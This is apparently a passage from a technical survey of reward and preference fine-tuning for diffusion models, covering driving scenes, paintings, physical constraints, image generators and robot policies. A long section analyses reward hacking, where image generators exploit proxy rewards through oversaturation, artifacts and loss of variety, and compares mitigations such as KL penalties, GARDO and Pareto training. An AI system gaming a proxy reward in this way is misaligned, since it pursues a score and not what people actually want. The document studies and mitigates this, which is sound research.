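| Model | Future information | Off-road | Vehicle collisions | Guide cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
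| CTG++ | No | 3.41% | 4.29% | 0.091 |
| MuDi | Yes | 2.12% | 0.20% | 0.052 |
| MuDi | No | 3.39% | 2.76% | 0.052 |
| MuDi-Pro | Yes | 1.73% | 0.03% | 0.044 |
| MuDi-Pro | No | 1.77% | 0.03% | 0.044 |

Preference training nearly eliminated vehicle collisions and, without future information, halved off-road driving. Yu and colleagues measured realism by average acceleration and jerk, which shows whether the movement is smooth but not whether it resembles human driving. This measure stayed at 0.0021 with two guides and worsened from 0.0034 to 0.0038 when they added the target speed. They tested only the traffic, so it is unknown whether these scenarios expose more faults in a self-driving vehicle.

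### A tree of criteria for paintings

A single score can't record that a painting has a strong composition but muddy colours. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preference*, worked with painting experts on criteria that keep such judgements separate. The criteria form a five-level tree that starts from seven dimensions, such as composition, brushwork and light, and ends in 246 pairs of positive and negative attributes. Only the attributes relevant to a painting apply to it, and these can include both kinds. For example, a painting may have a circular composition but also the associated fault that nothing breaks the shape of the circle.

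An AI agent, rather than the experts themselves, used the experts' tree to assign attributes to 10,277 paintings, about 80% of which were used for training. The method, Complex Preference Optimization (CPO), has two stages.

In the first stage, an auxiliary diffusion model learns the attributes by ordinary fine-tuning, with each painting's positive and negative labels added to its prompt. In the second stage, this model is frozen and supplies two targets for every noisy painting $x_t$. Write $\epsilon_1$ for its noise prediction, $c$ for the prompt, and $A^+$ and $A^-$ for the positive and negative attributes:

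$$z^w = (1-\omega)\,\epsilon_1(x_t, A^-) + \omega\,\epsilon_1(x_t, c, A^+)$$

$$z^l = (1-\omega)\,\epsilon_1(x_t) + \omega\,\epsilon_1(x_t, c, A^+, A^-)$$

With $\omega = 2$, the value Meng and colleagues chose, the winning target $z^w$ exaggerates the step from the faults to the strengths. The losing target $z^l$ exaggerates a description that includes both the faults and the positive labels, because a fault such as an unbroken circle makes sense only in a circular composition.

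The loss is that of Diffusion-DPO with these targets in place of the added noise:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\Big(-B\big[\lVert z^w-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2 - \lVert z^w-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 - \lVert z^l-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2 + \lVert z^l-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\big]\Big)$$

The final model $\epsilon_\theta$ receives only the prompt, so users don't have to list attributes. Training also doesn't require pairs of paintings, since both targets come from the same painting.

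Like other losses based on Diffusion-DPO, this one can be unstable. The pull towards $z^w$ weakens as the prediction approaches it, while the push away from $z^l$ grows with distance from $z^l$. For example, if $z^w = 1$ and $z^l = 0$, the difference between the two squared errors is $(1-\epsilon_\theta)^2 - \epsilon_\theta^2 = 1 - 2\epsilon_\theta$. This is $-1$ when the prediction equals $z^w$, but $-5$ when the prediction is 3, far from both targets. The loss therefore keeps falling as the prediction overshoots $z^w$, and only the flattening of the logistic function slows the overshooting. Meng and colleagues rescaled the push to match the strength of the pull, so both shrink to zero as the prediction reaches $z^w$.

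They compared the methods on two image generators, using the labelling agent to count the faults in 300 generated images.

| Model | Faults per image | FID | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL | 5.84 | 89.5 | 0.265 | 0.52 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 5.79 | 93.1 | 0.291 | 0.92 |
| SDXL, SPO | 5.77 | 88.5 | 0.291 | 0.92 |
| SDXL, CPO | 5.18 | 87.4 | 0.304 | 0.93 |
| FLUX | 5.12 | 95.7 | 0.285 | 0.87 |
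| FLUX, Diffusion-DPO | 4.40 | 104.8 | 0.321 | 1.15 |
| FLUX, CPO | 3.78 | 104.7 | 0.321 | 1.15 |

CPO's advantage is clearest in the number of faults, but this is also the least independent measure because the agent that counted the faults also labelled the training data. When ten people checked 100 annotated paintings, they agreed with 89% of the agent's labels, with agreement ranging from 82% for shape and form to 96% for colour. This check covered only the labels the agent had assigned, so it doesn't show how many faults the agent missed.

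Better evidence comes from a study in which ten people with a background in art or design compared images on the seven dimensions. They preferred CPO to Diffusion-DPO 84% of the time on FLUX and 64% of the time on SDXL, where both models had extra training against negative preferences. Yet the two FLUX models have almost identical HPSv2 and ImageReward scores. Although the study was small, this suggests that those reward models don't measure some qualities that trained viewers notice.

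The full tree may be more detailed than necessary, because most of the benefit came from keeping the seven dimensions separate. When Meng and colleagues averaged the dimensions into one score, training left the number of faults at 5.84, the same as in the original model. Using a win or loss for each dimension reduced it to 5.27, and using the full set of attributes reduced it only slightly further, to 5.18.

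### Constraints trained on the model's own samples

Some requirements can't be traded off against other qualities. In generated motion, for example, two solid objects can't occupy the same space. Developers can express such a constraint as a function $\ell(x)$ that is zero for every allowed sample and positive otherwise, such as the depth by which two objects overlap.

The simplest way to use this function is to correct samples during generation, moving each half-finished sample in the direction that reduces $\ell$. Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026), in *Integration Matters*, tested one such method, MPGD, on simulated balls bouncing in a box. It prevented every overlap, but with 50 denoising steps the balls jittered and turned sharply to avoid one another, because the corrections had pushed the samples into states that the denoiser had not learned to handle. More steps allow smaller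 corrections. With 200 steps, the largest jump in the balls' total energy fell from 2.97 to 0.04, close to the physics simulator's 0.03. However, a planner that must respond within a fraction of a second may not have time for 200 steps.

Adding $\ell$ to ordinary training has a different weakness, which is that $\ell$ gives almost no signal at low noise levels. Ordinary training adds noise to real samples, which obey the constraint, so when the noise is low the denoiser's predictions nearly always obey it too. During generation, however, early errors can survive until little noise remains. The model therefore needs to learn to repair almost clean samples in which two balls still overlap, but training rarely includes them.

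Liang and colleagues' method, IMCD, trains on rollouts, which are complete runs of the model's own sampler. Each rollout starts from pure noise and uses the same steps as later generation. The method measures $\ell$ on the finished sample $\tilde x_0$ and sends the gradient back through every denoising step, much like the full-length version of DRaFT. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{denoising}} + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde x_0)\big]$$

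where $\kappa$ adjusts automatically to keep the two terms at a similar size, so the constraint still matters when violations become rare. A small network also learns how strongly to correct the sample at each step.

The denoising term keeps the model close to real data. Liang and colleagues left out a KL penalty because their pretrained model often broke the constraints, and staying close to it could preserve those errors. Their results on the bouncing balls support this choice. The two violation columns give the share of frames with at least one violation, and all methods used 50 steps.

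| Method | Overlapping balls | Balls outside the box | Largest energy jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 39.8% | 6.0% | 0.04 |
| MPGD (correction during generation) | 0% | 0% | 2.97 |
| Adjoint matching | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| DPOK | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.03 |
| IMCD | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.06 |

Adjoint matching and DPOK, which both penalise divergence from the pretrained model, left more violations than IMCD and fitted the real data much less well. When Liang and colleagues trained on noised real samples instead of rollouts, 2.8% of frames had overlapping balls, compared with 0.01% when they used rollouts and even fewer trainable parts.

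They also predicted three seconds of real traffic from one second of observation. Sideways movement in the table means the largest sideways shift of any vehicle between two frames, which is close to zero for real cars.

| Scene | Method | Off-road | Collisions | Sideways movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging lanes | Pretrained model | 9.0% | 0.42% | 0.41 |
| Merging lanes | MPGD | 3.8% | 0.29% | 0.34 |
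| Merging lanes | IMCD | 0.3% | 0.00% | 0.43 |
| Roundabout | Pretrained model | 23.9% | 1.70% | 0.49 |
| Roundabout | MPGD | 12.0% | 1.42% | 0.65 |
| Roundabout | IMCD | 1.2% | 0.01% | 1.06 |

IMCD greatly reduced violations in both scenes, but in the roundabout it did so partly by sliding cars sideways, twice as far as the pretrained model did and further than MPGD did. The constraint covered collisions and the edge of the road but not how a car can move, so training could satisfy it with impossible motion.

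The constraint is hard only in that it requires $\ell$ to be zero. Training makes violations rare but does not guarantee that none occur. An alternative is to project each partially denoised sample onto the nearest allowed one. This requires an explicit formula for the allowed region, and Liang and colleagues note that repeated projection can distort the result.

### Who sets the weights, and what goes unmeasured

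NAVSIM takes its weights from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan challenge, an earlier planning competition. It reports that the top three entries in its own 2024 competition would have kept their places if the three averaged terms had been weighted equally. But a planner trained to maximise the score may be more sensitive to a change in the weights than this ranking was.

PDM-Closed also defines full progress. Human drivers reach only 87.5% of it, so a planner can raise its score by driving further in four seconds than a person would.

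Other developers have made very different choices. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test, in which simulated traffic reacts to the vehicle. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026), its score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and by 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. One of its two scoring protocols also multiplies the score by 0.7 each time the vehicle drives too slowly. Under that protocol, driving too slowly twice lowers the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian, since $0.7^2 = 0.49$.

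Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM and Bench2Drive on eight planners. The rank correlation between the overall scores was 0.90, but NAVSIM's progress term alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive score, and its collision term only 0.45. The planners' collision subscores all lay between 97.8% and 99.5%, so there was little variation to correlate with the Bench2Drive score. That score also rewards finishing the route, so the result doesn't mean that collisions matter less for safety.

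The original NAVSIM score ignores traffic lights, stop signs and most collisions from behind, and other road users never react to the planned movement. Version 2 fills some of these gaps. It multiplies the score by two more terms, for driving direction and traffic lights (*Vault*, 2026). It also adds lane keeping to the weighted average and splits comfort into two terms. Lane keeping and the two comfort terms each have a weight of 2. A second stage then tests the planner in synthetic continuations of the scene, where the surrounding traffic responds to the plan (*FPD-Drive*, 2026).

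More rules also create more ways to misjudge good driving. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DriveCritic* that expert human drivers scored only 0.90 to 0.92 on version 2, mainly because they lost points for progress and lane keeping. The lane-keeping term drops to zero if a car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even when the driver is leaving room for a stopped vehicle. The benchmark can waive a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule in that scene, so these figures may overstate the problem for planners. Song and colleagues also collected pairs of trajectories for which the score seemed likely to be wrong. When the choice was between lane keeping and progress, the annotator preferred the human driver's trajectory 92% of the time. One of the researchers labelled the whole test set. Because the pairs were chosen as difficult cases,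 the result doesn't show how common such errors are.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tried to fix this by having a vision-language model decide which rules apply in each scene. It was tested on clips of human driving that were chosen for their low rule scores and that annotators had marked as reasonable or unreasonable. Given one clip of each kind, the version 2 score ranks the reasonable one higher 58% of the time, compared with 79% for DriveJudge. But DriveJudge combines the selected rules in a weighted average that includes collision avoidance, so progress can once again offset a collision. The language model can also leave out the collision rule entirely.

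## When does a higher reward stop meaning a better output?

Any reward that a computer can calculate is a proxy for what people want. Early in training, the reward and the quality of the outputs usually improve together. With more training, the reward can keep rising without the outputs getting better, because the model starts making outputs that the reward's developers didn't have in mind and that the reward scores unreliably. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

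He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, define the problem formally. Write $\tilde R$ for the proxy reward, $R$ for the true one, and $J(\pi, R)$ for the average true reward of a model $\pi$. The proxy is hackable if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \text{ that maximises } J(\pi, \tilde R)$$

A model with the best possible proxy score can be worse than the model that training started from. In the earlier example with three pictures, the rewards were 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Suppose C is garish and the reward model overrates it, while people like only B, so the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.

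| | Reference model | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | No KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average proxy reward | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Average true reward | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0 |

This proxy is hackable, yet a moderate amount of training on it still helps. In practice, nobody can compute the second row, so researchers have to estimate it with other automatic scores or by asking people.

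### What reward hacking looks like

The defects depend on the reward. An aesthetic predictor scores the picture without using the prompt, and in *PRDP* (2024), DDPO without a KL penalty produced similar pictures for all 45 animal names in the training set. Models of human preference tend to give higher scores to vivid colours, which leads to oversaturation. Object detectors give high scores to objects that are easy to detect, so backgrounds become plain or disappear. Wang and colleagues also list duplicated objects, asymmetrical faces, grid-like textures, huge lettering (from text-accuracy rewards) and videos in which nothing moves.

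Loss of variety is harder to notice, since each picture may look fine on its own. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, used DDPO to fine-tune a face generator on an aesthetic score. The average score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the new faces clustered around the original model's highest-scoring face. They traced the loss of variety to the early denoising steps, which determine a face's overall structure. Their remedy partially noises a finished image and trains the steps that remove that noise, so the structure mostly survives. This presumably works better for rewards that depend on detail than for those that depend on layout.

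### Eight rewards and 202 pairs of pictures

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained one image generator on several rewards and tracked many other scores during training. The generator, Janus-Pro, is autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces text. The study therefore tests the rewards, many of which diffusion researchers also use, but not diffusion training.

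Each reward mostly improved its own kind of score. Training on HPS, a model of human preference, raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but made the diffusion model worse at including the right objects. Training on an object detector, or on a language model that judges how well an image matches its prompt, had the opposite effect. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier but smaller gains, and the colours remained oversaturated. Distortions such as bent tennis rackets and extra limbs appeared under every reward.

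To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Each pair shared a prompt, but only one of the two pictures had visible artifacts. For the accuracy in the table, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Reward | Preferred the clean picture | Tie | Preferred the flawed picture | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
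| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM (prompt match) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The accuracies don't distinguish ties from wrong rankings. The object detector gave both pictures the same score 71% of the time, but it scored the clean one higher in 46 of the other 59 pairs. Training on a reward with so many ties does little to discourage artifacts. MANIQA and the aesthetic score rated the flawed picture higher more often than not, so training on them could encourage artifacts. With 202 pairs, the results for HPS and DeQA are indistinguishable from guessing.

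Hong and colleagues added their own reward, ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model's answer to whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is $p_{\text{no}}/(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}})$, where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the model's probabilities of answering yes and no. They used an automatic procedure to rewrite the question until it separated clean from flawed pictures in a set of about 200, and didn't train the model itself. The comparison favours ArtifactReward because they tuned it for exactly this distinction, while the other rewards have other purposes.

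Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward made the pictures more realistic, according to GPT-4o. The overall score below is weighted 70% for consistency with the prompt, 20% for realism and 10% for aesthetics.

| Training reward | Realism, small model | Overall, small model | Realism, large model | Overall, large model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.451 |
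| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.329 | 0.517 | 0.469 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.379 | 0.570 | 0.516 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.523 |

These results are more positive than the paper's account of them. Every reward improved the small model, despite the artifacts. Only the large model trained on HPS met the formal definition, which requires a lower overall score than before training. ArtifactReward's main drawback is a lower aesthetic score, which fell from 0.60 to 0.52 in the small model trained on all three rewards.

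### Do the Flow-GRPO and GARDO results conflict?

The Flow-GRPO paper (Liu et al.) reports that "very little reward hacking occurred". The GARDO paper (He et al.) reports that plain Flow-GRPO, trained to draw text accurately, produces noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. Both teams trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the same text prompts. The main difference is the KL penalty, which the recommended version of Flow-GRPO includes (with $\beta = 0.04$ for this task) and the plain version in the GARDO experiments omits.

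| Experiment | KL penalty | Text accuracy | ImageReward | PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flow-GRPO paper | Before training | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO paper | None | 0.93 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Flow-GRPO paper | $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| GARDO paper | Before training | 0.58 | 0.83 | 22.40 |
| GARDO paper | None | 0.93 | 0.61 | 21.82 |
| GARDO paper | $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.86 | 0.90 | 22.45 |

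The two papers report almost the same numbers for training without a penalty, and both found that a penalty protects image quality, so their results don't conflict. Liu and colleagues also saw reward hacking without the penalty, including the loss of variety after PickScore training described earlier.

The papers differ on how much the penalty lowers scores. Liu and colleagues trained for longer with the penalty and reached about the same text accuracy as without it. When He and colleagues compared models after the same 600 steps, the penalised model was 7 points behind. On GenEval, after 2,000 steps, it was 14 points behind (0.81 against 0.95).

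The penalty with the smaller $\beta$ caused the larger delay, but the two values of $\beta$ aren't comparable because He and colleagues did not divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation in their penalised runs. If that standard deviation is 0.2, leaving out the division makes the advantages five times smaller, so $\beta = 0.01$ has as much weight relative to the reward as $\beta = 0.05$ would have had with the division. They left it out to avoid amplifying tiny differences in reward, and this change alone reduced hacking slightly.

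*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that the penalty mainly slows training, and that runs with and without it show similar hacking once they reach similar rewards. This is hard to reconcile with the GenEval runs described earlier, where Flow-GRPO reached the same reward with and without the penalty but kept its image quality only with it. Liang and colleagues used a different training algorithm and no classifier-free guidance, and they describe the similarity as qualitative. The measured scores therefore support Flow-GRPO's finding, at least for that model and penalty strength, although Liu and colleagues also report occasional hacking on certain prompts with the penalty on.

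### Choosing a penalty, and what it penalises

A KL coefficient $\beta$ that works well for one model can be useless for another. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which used DRaFT, SDXL made high-quality images with $\beta = 10$. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each value tested required a separate 32-GPU-hour run.

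The usual penalty also acts on the denoising steps rather than on the finished images. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, keep a version of it for stability and add a term that depends on the finished images. One form of this term rewards variety. The method converts each image $x$ into a feature vector $z(x)$ of length 1 and adds to its reward

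$$-\lambda\, z(x)\cdot \text{average of } z \text{ over the group's other images}$$

Suppose three images in a group of four are identical and the fourth has nothing in common with them. Each of the three has an average similarity of 0.67 to the rest of the group, and the fourth has an average of 0. After the group mean is subtracted, the three lose $0.17\lambda$ each and the fourth gains $0.5\lambda$. Other forms of the term compare the new images with the reference model's.

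Passaro and colleagues added these terms to Reinforce Adjoint Matching and compared models that had reached the same reward, so a method couldn't look safe merely because it had learned less. Diversity was up to 29% higher than with the KL penalty alone, with equal or less drift from the original model. In one comparison, the variety term raised diversity by 17% and increased training time by 1%.

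### Penalising only the suspicious images

He and colleagues argue that a penalty on every image is wasteful, because only images with misleadingly high rewards need one. GARDO looks for these by comparing the training reward with two other reward models, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Let $w$ be the share of the batch that an image beats on a given score. The image's uncertainty is

$$U(x) = w_{\text{training}}(x) - \tfrac12\big(w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x) + w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big)$$

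An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 20% on aesthetics and 10% on ImageReward, has an uncertainty of 0.80. GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current one after at most 100 gradient steps, or sooner if the divergence gets too large, so the penalty limits how fast the model drifts but not how far. Finally, it multiplies every positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. A good image that nearly duplicates another therefore gets almost no advantage, and a bad image gains nothing from being unusual.

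The table shows the results of training on GenEval for 2,000 steps.

| Method | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

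GARDO learned as fast as the unpenalised model and avoided most of the damage, though its HPSv3 score was below the original model's. The paper counts the aesthetic score and ImageReward among its unseen metrics. GARDO does not maximise either, but it uses both to choose which images to penalise, so they are not independent tests. The diversity metric is not independent either, because it uses the same image features as GARDO's diversity term.

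Looser regularisation also helped models learn to draw ten objects, which the original model could hardly do, after training on pictures of one to nine. The original succeeded 1% of the time, a model with a penalty of $\beta = 0.04$ on every image 9%, an unpenalised model 28% and GARDO 38%.

DiffusionNFT, the faster forward-process method, is also vulnerable to reward hacking. After 400 steps on GenEval without a penalty, its diversity score fell from 21.8 to 11.8 and its HPSv3 score from 9.70 to 5.66. With GARDO, HPSv3 rose to 12.17, but diversity still fell to 14.6. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), DiffusionNFT produced fewer blank white backgrounds with a KL penalty of varying strength, and the reward stayed high.

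GARDO depends on its extra reward models. If they have the same blind spot as the training reward, GARDO will treat an image that exploits it as safe. He and colleagues add that the method may need too much computation for video generators, which already require far more than image generators.

### Training on several rewards

Adding a second reward can restore qualities that the first doesn't measure. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, their model drew the right objects but left out the backgrounds. Adding HPS restored the backgrounds. They found that a second reward delays reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, so they still recommend stopping training early. Combining rewards also slows progress on each one. After 300 rounds of training, their model scored 0.976 on GenEval when trained on that reward alone and 0.924 when trained on three rewards. *DiffusionRVGE* (2026)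 used a combined reward as a "quality floor" when training a model to draw text. The model reached a text accuracy of 0.97, and the images the researchers inspected still contained full scenes.

A weighted sum of rewards has the same weakness as the plain sum of driving subscores. Take three pictures with these scores:

| Picture | Prompt match | Human preference | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
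| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Moving from R to P raises the sum of the two scores, although people would like the result less. Pareto methods accept only changes that make no score worse. Q dominates R because it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Nothing dominates P or Q, so they form the Pareto front, the set of best available compromises.

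In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the Pareto front as a training target. Before training, their method generates 50 images for each prompt and finds the front for that prompt. They use a separate front for each prompt because the highest achievable score varies between prompts, and they argue that training towards an unreachable score encourages shortcuts. During training, the method solves an optimal transport problem to pair the scores of dominated images with points on the front at the lowest total squared distance. It then backpropagates that distance through the last two denoising steps. In a later stage, each image moves towards newly generated images that dominate it.

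The choice of rewards also matters. Ba and colleagues tested how often four reward models predicted people's choices between images. CLIP was right 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP 88% each, though ICT and one of the two test sets come from the same group. One method uses a vision-language model to check for early signs of reward hacking during training, remove the weak reward responsible and return to an earlier checkpoint.

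To measure success, they count the images that beat the original model's on every reward at once, and those that lose on every reward.

| Training method | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| All four, equal weights | 26.6% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| All four, best weights tried | 29.5% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Pareto method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

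The third row takes the best figure in each column from several sets of weights. If two rewards were independent and training changed nothing, both would improve in 25% of images by chance, so the weighted sums achieved rather little on the first measure. The Pareto method did much better, but only one image in six improved on all four rewards. The extra work is small. Finding the fronts takes two hours, about 12% of training time, and each training step takes 3% longer.

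### Held-out metrics and human raters

The easiest way to detect reward hacking is to track scores not used in training. Liu and colleagues used five, including DeQA, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. But on the 202 pairs, DeQA did no better than guessing and the aesthetic score did worse. Flow-GRPO's stable scores are good evidence that its images did not become blurry or faded, but weak evidence that they did not gain extra limbs. A held-out metric can also resemble the training reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why training on PickScore without a penalty did not lower their quality scores.

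Human raters can notice faults that no metric covers, as they did in Meng and colleagues' earlier study of paintings. Ba and colleagues asked ten people to compare images for 300 prompts. The raters preferred the Pareto method's images to the original model's 76% of the time, to those of one weighted-sum model 80% of the time, and to those of the model trained on HP alone only 61% of the time. The last figure suggests that a good single reward provides a fair share of the benefit.

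The papers differ in how they use human raters. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) collected human ratings, including some for diversity of skin tone. *EasyTune* (2026), which fine-tunes a generator of human movement, ran a user study specifically to check for reward hacking. Hong and colleagues had people label the 202 pairs but used AI judges to score the trained models. The Flow-GRPO and GARDO papers report only automatic metrics and sample images, so the comparison of their KL penalties is not based on human ratings.

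Human studies can also miss a loss of variety. Raters usually see one image per prompt from each model, so a model that always produces the same attractive picture can win every comparison. To detect the loss, researchers have to show raters several images for the same prompt.

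## Does alignment make robot policies safer?

A diffusion policy generates a short run of actions, called a chunk, then observes the result before generating the next, so each action changes the inputs for later ones. If a gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the cup may tip, leaving the policy to act in a scene that its demonstrations may never have included, where its next error is likely to be larger. Even if errors were unrelated, a 1% chance of a serious mistake in each chunk would mean that only about 60% of attempts at a 50-chunk task finished without one. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robotic manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) add that an early error can stay hidden for several steps and surface only when the robot later touches something.

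The reward also arrives later. An image gets its score after the last denoising step, but a robot's success or failure may not be known until it has executed dozens of chunks. With 50 chunks of 20 denoising steps each, training has to divide one reward among 1,000 decisions.

### Denoising inside a longer task

*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) handled this by placing DDPO's decision process inside the robot's own. In the resulting method, DPPO, the outer layer runs over chunks, indexed by $i$, and the inner layer runs over denoising steps, indexed by $t$. The state is the robot's observation $s_i$ together with the partly denoised chunk $a_i^t$, and the decision is the slightly cleaner chunk $a_i^{t-1}$. During denoising, the observation stays fixed and the reward is zero. Once the chunk is clean, the robot executes it, collects any reward, makes a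 new observation $s_{i+1}$ and starts again from fresh noise.

As in DDPO, the probability of every denoising step is known, and the policy gradient is now a sum over both layers:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\sum_t A_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a_i^{t-1}\mid a_i^t, s_i)\Big], \qquad A_{i,t} = \gamma^{\,t-1}\big(G_i - V(s_i)\big)$$

$G_i$ is the total discounted reward from chunk $i$ onwards, and $V(s_i)$ is a second network's estimate of that total from the observation alone. The difference $G_i - V(s_i)$ is positive when the chunk turned out better than expected. The factor $\gamma^{t-1}$ gives less weight to the noisier steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the last denoising step has a weight of 1 and the tenth from the end 0.39.

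DPPO usually trains only the last few denoising steps. It copies the network, keeps the original frozen for the early steps, and updates the copy, which runs the late ones. In one set of experiments, the policy had 20 steps and DPPO tuned the last 10. Ren and colleagues found that this saved time and memory without lowering final performance, probably because the frozen early steps already produce a rough version of a demonstrated movement, which the late steps have enough freedom to correct. The early steps also contribute a noisy gradient. In *Beyond Imitation*, a study of robot navigation, Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied how many of the final steps they included in the policy gradient. The success rate was 56.7% with three steps, 58.7% with seven and 53.2% with all ten.

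The results on task success are strong. Ren and colleagues pretrained a policy on 50 simulated demonstrations of a furniture assembly task, then fine-tuned it in simulation with a reward for each completed stage. Without further training, it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials on a real arm. A simpler policy, which draws each chunk of actions from a single Gaussian, reached 88% success in simulation after the same kind of fine-tuning, but its movements were jittery and it failed every trial on the real arm. The diffusion policy explores by adding noise and then denoising, so the movements it tries during fine-tuning stay close to the demonstrations, which probably helped it transfer to the real arm.

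However, both the reward and the test considered only whether the arm finished the assembly. An arm that scraped the table and then inserted the leg would have received the full reward and counted as a success.

### Preferences about how to do a task

*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) replaces the task reward with one learned from human preferences. An annotator compares pairs of single moments from the policy's runs, such as two gripper positions, and marks the better one. *FDPP* fits a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, using 1,024 pairs for each preference. The reward for a chunk is the sum of the scores of the states it leads to. Since every chunk gets its own reward, the policy gradient treats each one as a complete episode and doesn't have to assign credit across the whole task.

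The learned reward doesn't measure whether the robot finishes the task, so a KL penalty has to preserve that ability. Chen and colleagues tried several penalty strengths on a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. With a strong penalty, the policy barely changed. With a very weak one, it followed the preference but often failed to place the block.

They tested three preferences, all in simulation.

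| Preference | Measure | Before | After | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep out of a marked area while pushing | Runs that stay out | 0% | 100% | 98% → 90% |
| Stack one block centrally on another | Final offset | 3.9 cm | 0.9 cm | 88% → 92% |
| Line up the edges of the two blocks | Final angle between them | 33° | 21° | 88% → 96% |

(The text of the paper describes the first row as the share of runs that enter the area, but the plotted paths suggest the reverse.)

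Avoiding the marked area is the closest this experiment comes to a safety requirement, and it is the only preference that made the robot worse at its task. The detour lengthened the average run from 58 steps to 120. Neat stacking, by contrast, also makes a stack less likely to fall. The reward model's scores stay near zero in places the original policy never visited, so any part of the marked area missing from the comparisons would carry no penalty. Fine-tuning changes the robot's route, which makes it more likely to reach such places. This weakness would matter more if the area were a real hazard.

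In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) worked with real robots folding trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. People differ in how they like clothes folded, and the differences are easier to demonstrate than to describe. For each garment, the researchers recorded three folding styles, using one for 60 preferred demonstrations, another for 60 rejected ones, and the third to train the reference model.

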